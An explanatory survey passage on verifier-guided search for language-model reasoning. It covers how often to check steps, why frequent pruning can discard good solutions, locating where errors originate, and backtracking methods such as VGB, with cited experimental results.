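4. The program goes back to the first stage and repeats until the solutions are complete.

With *g* = 3, the four candidates from one beam share every step but the last, so the model generates alternatives only at every third step.

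### What a longer interval saves

If a solution has *L* steps and the program keeps *B*₁ beams with *B*₂ branches each, the amount of work is

steps written = *B*₁ × (*g* − 1 + *B*₂) × *L* / *g*

verifier calls = *B*₁ × *B*₂ × *L* / *g*.

For a 12-step solution with four beams and four branches, this gives:

| Steps between checks (*g*) | Steps written | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 |
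| 2 | 120 | 96 |
| 3 | 96 | 64 |
| 4 | 84 | 48 |
| 12 | 60 | 16 |

Checking every third step (*g* = 3) instead of every step (*g* = 1) cuts the verifier calls from 192 to 64. It also halves the generation work, because the model writes two out of every three steps only once for each beam, instead of writing four versions of every step.

The last row is only roughly equivalent to best-of-N, though Chen and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Best-of-16 would generate 192 steps, whereas this loop drops 12 of the 16 openings after their first step and completes only the other four.

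The paper calculates total compute by multiplying the number of steps and calls by the size of the model that handles them. It counts a check as taking no more compute than generating one token with the verifier, and its published totals imply that writing a step takes about 187 times as much compute as checking it. Nearly all the reported savings therefore come from writing less. Real checks take more compute because the verifier also has to read the new step.

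With a longer interval between checks, a search generates less text, so it can use more beams under a fixed budget.

### Results on MATH-500 and AIME

The experiments used MATH-500 and 90 AIME problems, and a step was whatever the model wrote between blank lines. The strongest generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On MATH-500, its best accuracy was about 4 points higher when checking every three steps (*g* = 3) than when checking every step (*g* = 1). With *g* = 3, it reached about 88% using a quarter of the computation that *g* = 1 needed to reach 87.5%.

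The 4-point figure may overstate the gain. In another set of results for the same two models, beam search peaks at 89.3%. Choosing the best interval for each difficulty level with hindsight gives 90.8%, so the gain over that peak would be at most 1.5 points. The two sets of runs may have used different settings.

Llama-3.2-3B, a general model not specially trained in mathematics, did best on MATH-500 with a check after every step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, paired with a larger 7-billion-parameter verifier, did best with a check every two steps (*g* = 2), and checking every four (*g* = 4) hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong generators need fewer checks because they can write several correct steps in a row. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairings, and the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B pairing differs from the others in its verifier as well as its generator.

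The best interval also depends on the compute budget. With little computation, checking every step was usually safer, and longer intervals did better as the budget grew. With a large budget, using the 7-billion-parameter verifier every two steps also worked better than using the small one at every step. Using the computation saved by less frequent checks for extra branches helped much less.

The effect of difficulty is less clear. On the MATH problems, which are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, accuracy began to fall at shorter intervals when the problems were harder. AIME problems are harder still, yet with medium and large budgets all three pairings tended to do better on them with longer intervals. Difficulty probably affects the best interval in two opposing ways. The generator makes more mistakes on hard problems, which is a reason to check more often, but the verifier's scores are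 also less reliable, which is a reason to act on them less often.

### Choosing the interval for each problem

The adaptive version sets *g* by the problem's difficulty level and the budget. Chen and colleagues chose the values of *g* on 250 separate problems, then tested them on MATH-500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with the strongest generator. Diverse search splits the budget among several smaller, independent beam searches.

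| Candidates per problem | Adaptive interval | Beam search | Diverse search | Best-of-N | Adaptive computation, beam search = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90.1 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 51 |
| 128 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 51 |
| 256 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 59 |

The adaptive version beat beam search by up to 3.1 points, but it beat diverse search by only two to five problems out of 500. The reduction in computation is more convincing than these gains. The problem's difficulty must be known before the method starts, and the checking interval stays the same for the whole solution, even if some parts are harder than others.

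### Checking a long chain of thought

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied how many tokens a reasoning model writes between checks. They counted tokens because steps are hard to define in a long chain of thought. Their verifier estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in a right answer. The model writes a full block of text for every candidate before the verifier scores it, so the total amount of text is about the same for any block size. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of timing than Variable-Granularity Search.

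One experiment on the 2024 AIME varied the block length between checks from 16 to 16,384 tokens. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets, and more frequent checks did worse. Responses averaged about 11,200 tokens, so the best schedule checked each solution only two or three times. The test had only 30 problems, so the exact best length is uncertain.

The few checks in the middle helped when the final answer was chosen by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. Across four competitions, the search solved 45.7% of problems this way, compared with 43.2% when the same verifier scored only complete solutions. Searching gave no such benefit when the program returned the solution with the highest score instead.

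### Why waiting can help

Adjacent checks often give the same information. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. This redundancy alone makes frequent checks wasteful but not harmful.

Half-finished thoughts are also hard to judge. A solution to a bakery problem might begin "First we need the number of rolls", which is true but is little help in predicting whether the answer will be right. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, beam search got 71.9% right and best-of-8 got 72.7%. That difference could be due to chance, but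 beam search also generated considerably more text.

A step can be correct without bringing the solution closer to the answer. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a verifier may give a high score to a step that only restates the problem. Across tasks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, beam search guided by scores for each step's correctness averaged 46.0% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for a single unchecked solution and 58.7% for beam search guided by scores for the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The correctness scores did help on MATH, the source of the verifier's training problems, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 77.4%.

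### Good solutions thrown away

A third reason for waiting is that a fallible verifier that prunes often discards more good solutions. The compounding model also applies to the verifier's errors. Suppose that each round of pruning has a 2% chance of deleting every partial solution that could still succeed. The chance of having lost them all is then 22% after 12 rounds, compared with 8% after four. However, a longer interval between checks gives the model more time to build on a mistake.

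Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain why pruning favours wrong candidates. Suppose that one of *n* candidates is on the right track, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that every score contains random noise of typical size σ. The right candidate gets one random draw. The best-scoring wrong candidate is the luckiest of *n* − 1, which raises its score by roughly

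σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)).

For 16 candidates, this bonus is about 2.3σ. Setting it equal to Δ gives the largest pool for which searching should still help:

*n* = 1 + *e*^(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice the noise and 91 if it is three times the noise, so a somewhat better verifier allows a much larger search. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, because a beam search keeps several candidates and loses the right one only if enough wrong ones outscore it.

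Even pruning at every step can improve accuracy if the scores are good enough. In tests by Dalal and colleagues on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, beam search guided by a process reward model was 3.4 to 8.9 points more accurate than generating a single solution. When the search scored candidates only by the probability the model assigned to its own text, accuracy did not improve for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. But a single solution is a weak baseline for a search that generates many candidates, and these tests don't show whether pruning less often would have worked better.

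### Testing the pruning explanation

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with generating independent solutions without pruning. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method produced one finished solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

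The search tried eight candidates per beam at every step, so it generated far more text for the same number of finished solutions. Comparing methods by the number of finished solutions therefore overstates the search's early advantage and understates how far it later fell behind.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the cause by completing each partial solution several times and checking whether it could still reach the right answer. With a verifier trained on final answers, 77% to 89% of failed searches had promising partial solutions at some point but kept none of them. In the rest, the model had failed to write a promising one.

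This is good evidence that pruning discards solutions that could have succeeded. It is weaker evidence for waiting a few steps between checks, because the search always pruned at every step. Coverage also increases with variety, but a user usually wants one answer, which a person or program has to pick from the 32.

A search can also avoid some of this damage while checking just as often. Instead of strictly keeping the top-ranked candidates, Yu and colleagues selected candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. This made the search 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely to keep a promising candidate when there was one.

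Fadeeva and colleagues tested the same idea on final answers. Their method checks every proposed step but accepts each one with a probability based on its score. Using only step scores, it averaged 61.8% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for a beam search that also used step scores. Both methods took a majority vote over five solutions. With larger budgets, beam search got worse on science questions and olympiad problems but remained competitive on MATH. Much of the harm seems to come from treating the scores as exact.

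Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, also keep the checking interval unchanged. Their search keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so that one inaccurate score does less damage. This improved searches guided by process reward models by 17% to 35% on average. Their theory assumes that scores are least reliable early in a solution. If so, a search might work better if it pruned rarely at first and more often later, which neither a fixed interval nor the adaptive version allows.

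### A formula for the best interval

In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) try to derive the best interval between checks mathematically. In their model, called GRACE, checking more often makes the verifier more accurate but uses more compute, so the same compute budget allows fewer solutions. They conclude that frequent checks are best for hard problems or large budgets, and less frequent checks are best for easy problems with small budgets.

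The model assumes that finer checks are more accurate, which is much of what it is meant to explain, and the work on half-finished reasoning gives reason to doubt this. Its algorithm also scores solutions only once they are complete and prunes nothing along the way, so the model covers neither the main benefit of an early check nor its main danger.

The mathematics has problems too. If each solution is right with probability δ and the model writes *N* of them, GRACE gives the chance of choosing a right one as

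1 − (1 − δ)^*N* × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the chance that the verifier picks correctly. With four solutions that are each right 30% of the time, this is at least 76%, even if *P* is zero and the verifier always picks a wrong answer. The paper also calls δ the difficulty, although a higher δ means an easier problem. Its formula for the budget at which fine checking becomes worthwhile gives a lower threshold for easy problems, the reverse of what the text concludes.

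The data support only part of the conclusion. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Problems | Solutions per problem | Best-of-N, checked at the end (%) | Beam search, checked at every step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

Krasniqi and colleagues write that fine-grained checking wins on both easy and hard problems when the budget is large, but on easy problems it lost at both budgets. Which method won depended on difficulty, and the budget changed only the margin. Their adaptive method solved one more of the 30 AIME problems than the best fixed method (36.7% compared with 33.3%).

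### Choosing when to check a coding agent

All these experiments concern mathematics. The closest comparison on code is *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which varied how often a coding agent compared alternatives before acting. A step here is an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. At each check, the agent's model, MiniMax-M2.7, proposed five next actions and judged which was best. The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software.

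| When the agent compared actions | Steps with a comparison (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Cost, no comparisons = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 75.5 | 100 |
| At every step | 100 | 76.0 | 232 |
| Every five steps | 21 | 75.0 | 139 |
| While fixing the code | 9 | 76.2 | 135 |
| While finishing the task | 4 | 76.6 | 129 |

Checking at a fixed interval did no better than not checking, and a few checks near the end gave the best result, but the differences are too small to rank the schedules. Each row except the first is a single run, and repeated runs without comparisons varied by about 1.4 points.

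Zou and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to identify when a comparison was worthwhile. It scored every action the agent proposed, but requested alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. Over repeated runs, the agent solved 77.2% of tasks, up from 75.5%, at 9% higher cost. With a second agent model, the rate rose from 72.6% to 74.3%.

Intervening more often could also reduce the number of tasks solved. On 202 tasks with especially variable results, an agent using a simpler version of the trained verifier solved 72.3% when the verifier requested alternatives at about one step in 200, but only 67.2% when it did so at every step. Zou and colleagues suspect that the verifier, which they trained on clearly different actions, couldn't reliably rank the similar ones that a single model proposes. The agent follows only one path, and the verifier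 can replace a good action on that path with a worse one. It has more opportunities to do so when it intervenes at every step.

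## When the checker notices late: going back to where the mistake began

A search that permanently discards the candidates its verifier rates as weaker can't return to them if the verifier was wrong. Some methods therefore keep earlier states and go back to one of them. They have to choose which one, and the step a checker flags is often not the step where the solution went wrong.

### Origin and exposure

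Suppose a model begins the bakery problem by wrongly stating that each roll sells for £3. It then works out that there are 180 rolls, that 156 are left and that the bakery takes £468. The arithmetic is correct, so a checker may become suspicious only at the end, when it notices that the solution never used the bags of six. The error's origin, where the model introduced it, is the first line, and its exposure, where it becomes noticeable, is the last.

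Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, illustrate the gap with a medical question about a 10-year-old boy who recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin. The question is what is damaging the insulin-producing part of his pancreas. In the faulty solution, step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the genes and immune cells involved. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong, because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug that increases urination. A verifier that compared each step only with the earlier steps identified step 5 as the source of the error, but the correct answer was step 2. The example isn't ideal, because the two mistakes may be separate. It is hard to see how a hasty claim about the cause would lead a model to confuse a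 hormone with a diuretic.

Their method, PRO, needs no training and uses an ordinary language model for every judgement. It checks whether the question and the earlier steps support a step, and whether that step is a sound basis for the next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it and its successor into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest failure that remains is the exposure. To find the origin, the model proposes up to five candidates from the whole solution, always including the exposed step. It rewrites each candidate, tests whether the new version fits its surroundings, and uses the results to pick the most likely origin.

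Wang and colleagues prove that looking ahead to the next step can't delay the first alarm. This is true of adding any check, even one that flags every step, so the proof doesn't show that the earlier alarm comes at the right step.

The table compares PRO with GoV, the forward-only verifier from the medical example. The word problems are 400 GSM8K solutions in which people marked the first error. The medical set has 225 correct solutions and 225 with a planted error. All figures are percentages.

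| Model | Word problems, first error found: GoV | PRO | Medical, first error found: GoV | PRO | Medical, correct solutions passed: GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 | 76.8 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 33.8 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 | 70.5 | 12.4 | 27.1 | 88.4 | 86.7 |

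On word problems, PRO was only slightly better. On medical questions, it found 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it flagged errors in more than half of the correct solutions, and each false alarm would send a model back to rewrite correct work.

PRO did better relative to GoV when errors could spread further. On an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, PRO was one point behind GoV at the shallowest setting and ten points ahead at the deepest (56.5% against 46.6%).

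The final stage, which traces each inconsistency back to its source, matters most. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B found 44.9% of the first errors in word problems, versus 68.1% with the full method. Without any of the method's three additions, it found 56.3%. Looking harder for inconsistencies therefore made the answers worse unless the model also considered where each one came from.

### How well models find a first mistake

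BIG-Bench Mistake is a benchmark in which a model reads a worked solution and must find the first wrong step. Von Recum and colleagues used it to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones before disturbing models' reasoning in their own experiments. The table gives some of the scores they report, in per cent. In the bracket task, known as Dyck languages, a solution closes a series of open brackets in the right order.

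| Model | Brackets | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

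The two versions of Qwen3-30B performed almost equally on arithmetic and shuffled objects but very differently on word sorting. Reasoning training doesn't always help, since the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting. Even o3 failed to find the first error in more than a third of the word-sorting solutions. All five tasks follow fixed rules, so they are close to the stepwise end of the scale.

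Student solutions are less regular. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), GPT-4o found the first error in 54.5% of 1,002 wrong student solutions to school word problems, and in 63.6% when it also had a correct reference solution. On harder problems, where solutions averaged 13 steps, it found the first error in 39.3% without the reference solution and 43.7% with it.

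A reference solution may not help a model much in finding a student's error, because it can solve the problem in a different way. In one example, the student introduces an unknown *x* and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and doesn't use *x*. The researchers therefore had each model correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible and compare the two versions. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 405B found 24.1% of the errors with no help, 39.5% with the reference and 47.9% with the corrected solution.

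Rewriting the student's solution can also lower a model's score. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, scored 45.0% on the school problems with no help, but only 19.1% when given its own rewrite. It often left the student's first error in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. In one such case, it could solve the whole problem correctly by itself, including the step the student got wrong. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem hardly predicted whether a model would find the error in someone else's solution.

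The models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, as a checker might with the price of a roll in the bakery problem. They showed no such tendency with calculation errors.

These models are from 2024 or earlier and had no reasoning training, which probably explains part of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But newer models still have trouble with the long records that agents produce. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged individual steps correctly 81.6% of the time but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models on longer runs. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 named the exact step where a run went wrong 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. Accuracy fell as runs got longer, and the models were better at telling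 that a run contained an error than at finding it.

If the system guesses that the mistake began earlier than it did, it rewrites some good steps but removes the mistake, whereas a guess that is too late leaves the mistake in the prefix. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that smaller models tend to guess too late, and that models locate their own errors better when they write their reasoning as separate thoughts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which uses such guesses in training, warns against late guesses in its prompt: "Find the originating step, not just the symptom".

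### A score that comes one step late

A process reward model's scores can also be late or slightly wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two small examples to show how such errors add up when a method can only move forward.

In their setting, the ideal score for a partial solution is the chance that the model will finish it correctly, though real scores only estimate this chance. With ideal scores, the method never needs to go back. At each step, it multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by the score of the text with that token added, then picks a token at random in proportion to the results. This gives the same mixture of correct solutions as letting the model write freely and discarding the wrong solutions.

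In the first example, a solution is a string of the letters a, b and c, and it is correct if it contains no c. The model chooses each letter with equal probability. The verifier recognises every c, but it overrates strings that end in a, say by 10%. The forward-only method then chooses a with probability 1.1 / 2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. After 400 letters, the string contains about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation. After 40,000 letters, the shift would be almost ten standard deviations.

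All of these strings are still correct, so the bias wouldn't matter to somebody who needs only one solution, but it would if a and b stood for two different approaches and the user wanted to see both in their proper proportions.

In the second example, the verifier is one step late. The letters are now 0 and 1, and the aim is a mixture in which 73% of the digits are 1s. The verifier gives each string the correct score for that string without its last digit, so 0 and 1 get the same score when the method chooses the next digit. The method therefore writes each of them half of the time, as if it had no verifier. One step later, the scores show whether that digit was a good choice, and a method that can go back can still use them.

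### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats all possible partial solutions as a tree. The empty text is the root, each added step leads to a new branch, and the finished solutions are the leaves. From any partial solution, VGB can either add a step or delete the last one. It gives each of these moves a weight:

adding a step = the model's probability for that step × the score after adding it

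going back = the score of the present partial solution

It then picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. (The version in the proofs also stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons.)

With the late verifier, this rule makes VGB delete a digit 65% of the time if it is a 0 and 41% if it is a 1. VGB therefore keeps 1s more often, even though the verifier scored 0s and 1s equally when VGB wrote them.

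The rule also cancels the 10% bias towards a. The inflated score makes VGB more likely to write an a, but VGB also uses that score as the weight for deleting the a. VGB goes back about 51% of the time from a string that ends in a, and about 49% from one that ends in b.

VGB makes many extra moves. If the scores are perfect, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward, so VGB deletes its last step half of the time even when nothing is wrong. The number of moves such a walk needs grows with the square of the solution's length, whereas a forward-only method needs one move per step.

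The main guarantee assumes that finished solutions can be checked exactly and that every score for an unfinished solution is within a fixed factor of the ideal score. Under these assumptions, VGB can get as close as desired to the right mixture of solutions. A less accurate verifier makes the search longer but doesn't change the result. If scores can be wrong by a factor of two, the bound on the length of a run is 16 times as high as with perfect scores. A run may also stop on an unfinished solution, so several runs may be needed, and the total number of moves needed grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a small change would reduce this to the square.

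The second assumption requires the verifier to give a score of exactly zero to any partial solution that can no longer succeed, because the ideal score is zero and only zero is within a fixed factor of zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a verifier that overlooks a fatal mistake for even one step. A second theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average and needs no exact final check. But it guarantees only that VGB will rarely make a good solution much less likely than it should be, and its bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of the length.

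One experiment does test a verifier that misses fatal mistakes at first. The model writes blocks of four or five binary digits, and the last digit of each block is 1 if the digits before it contain an odd number of 1s. A solution is correct if every block ends in 0. The next-to-last digit determines whether a block will end in 0, but it is hard to train networks to tell odd counts from even ones, so for much of its training the verifier detects a bad block only when the last digit appears. During that stage, a forward-only method gets all of ten blocks right about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB found correct solutions faster at that stage than a forward-only method that restarted after each failure, and its lead grew with the number of blocks.

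### Brackets, test cases and the letter e

Rohatgi and colleagues also tested VGB on sequences of round and square brackets, using a small language model trained mostly on square ones. The model had to complete a sequence that began with 16 round brackets, which it could rarely do alone. The table gives results for 3,000 completions with each method. Best-of-eight draws eight candidates for each next bracket and keeps the highest-scoring one. Momentum makes VGB more likely to keep moving in the same direction.

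| Method | Steps per completion | Correct (%) | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Forward only | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Best-of-eight | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

VGB produced many more correct completions than the forward-only method, but it took 23 times as many steps. Best-of-eight was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps, though it kept generating the same few sequences.

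Someone who needs only one correct sequence could get it with less computation by running the forward-only method and starting again after each failure, since a short program can check finished brackets exactly. With a 58% success rate, this would take 17 / 0.58, or about 29 steps, on average. For solutions this short, VGB is useful mainly for producing variety. In tests with an exact final check, it reproduced the right mixture of sequences better than the forward-only method for all 12 openings. The version with momentum lost this advantage.

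In the bracket task, the forward-only method often made its first error at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of the 17 positions, and the verifier's average score dropped quickly afterwards. VGB therefore usually had a reason to go back long before the end.

In the programming experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote only one-line tests for a Python function that adds an item to a list. VGB and the forward-only method both had an exact final check and returned only valid tests, so the experiment compared the variety of those tests. VGB came closer to the right mixture of list lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for the forward-only method. The two were about equal in the types of item they used and the number of different tests they wrote. In a separate comparison of accuracy, VGB did better when the verifier could use the model's internal state at every token so far, but not when it could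 use only the state at the latest token.

VGB can work without a trained verifier. In another test, the same model had to write a sentence without the letter e, and a simple rule checked every partial sentence. One sentence from the forward-only method begins "Vicky is having a party and wants to buy two hamburgars". The model had evidently started the word before reaching the e, and could then continue only by misspelling it. VGB could delete the beginning of the word instead. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated VGB's sentences more coherent.

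*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the algorithm to models that fill in text in any order. This version can start from a finished draft and reopen parts of it for repair. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies a similar walk to image generation and planning. It reports that verifier errors can slow the walk down, and that the overhead of checking can cancel the gains when the budget is small.

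Without an exact final check, going back to an earlier step cannot make up for a verifier that scores solutions by the wrong criterion. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues about the guide words at the top of a dictionary page, the verifier gave higher scores to solutions that chose words with related meanings. The methods that followed the verifier gave the wrong answer, although a plain majority vote gave the right one.

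### Training a model to go back

VGB goes back according to a fixed rule. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small models to choose when to go back and how far.

They first trained a model on correct solutions. The model then generated several continuations from points along those solutions, and a program checked each step against the task's rules. If a continuation broke a rule, it became a training example in which the right response is to return to the point where it left the known solution. A correct answer can certainly be reached from that point, so the label may send the model back further than necessary, but it always sends it back far enough.

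When the trained model goes back, the software deletes the failed branch. The model might then repeat the mistake, so the software inserts a short note in place of the branch. The note gives the branch's first and last steps and the rule it broke.

Sudoku is a good test because an early digit can follow the rules but leave another cell with no possible digit. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 4×4 grids. In the hidden-graph task, the model must find a path through a network but sees only the exits from its current position, so it may reach a dead end several moves after the wrong turn. In Blocksworld, it rearranges stacks of blocks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

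| Task | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11 | 65 | 82 |
| Sudoku, hardest level | 0 | 48 | 66 |
| Sudoku with written explanations, mixed | 8 | 31 | 58 |
| Sudoku with written explanations, hardest | 0 | 20 | 34 |
| Hidden graph | 0 | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| Blocksworld | 0 | 29.4 | 50.4 |

Models trained without the notes solved fewer Sudoku puzzles, so the notes accounted for part of the improvement. Training longer on failed branches helped the models return to better points, but usually lowered the number of puzzles they solved. Evidently, a model also has to continue correctly after it goes back.

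The hidden graph gives the clearest evidence that the ability to go back caused the improvement. The trained model went back about twice per problem, and 48% of its returns went exactly to the last good position, compared with only 14% in Blocksworld. Across three runs, about a quarter of all Blocksworld tasks were solved only by the trained model. But only about 11% of these successes involved going back, so most of the improvement there must have come from something else, such as extra practice with unfinished plans.

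All these tasks have exact rules that a program can apply to every step. Beresnev and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for problems where the check is weaker or ambiguous.

### How far back to go

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives an example in which every step has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end. An algorithm that can return to its last good state needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for a 20-step solution. If it has to start from the beginning each time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds.

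They also prove that an algorithm never has to undo more than its latest step if it has an exact measure of the work remaining from every state. It keeps the best state so far, tries a next step, and discards that step unless it brings the solution closer. A method has to go back further only because its checker is late or inaccurate.

Azarmehr and colleagues show that inaccurate estimates are manageable if the errors are random and the algorithm can get fresh estimates of the same state. If the errors can follow any pattern, even small ones can make an efficient search impossible. A language model that misreads a question the same way every time is closer to the second case, so asking it again won't help much.

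For plain text, a saved state is just a copy of the prefix, whereas a coding agent also needs a copy of its files from the same moment. In both cases it still has to decide whether to use the saved state or start again. Suppose a solution has *n* steps, and going back to the suspected origin means rewriting *m* of them. If this removes the mistake with probability *q*, and the system starts from the beginning when it doesn't, the average cost is

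*m* + (1 − *q*) × *n*

steps. Starting from the beginning immediately costs *n*, so going back is cheaper only if *q* is greater than *m* / *n*. This ignores new mistakes in the rewritten part and assumes that a final check shows whether the old one is gone.

Because early guesses are safer than late ones, a system can go back a little further than its guess. When GPT-5.5 is used to locate the mistake in an agent's run, restarting three steps before its guess removes the mistake in at least 48.7% of cases. By the formula, this is worth trying whenever it means rewriting less than about half of the run.

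In the library program, the origin is the table in the first line, and almost everything after it depends on it. So *m* is nearly as large as *n*, and going back to the origin saves very little, however good the guess. The most useful thing to keep from the failed version would be a note, like the ones in the Sudoku experiment, that one person can have several books out at once.
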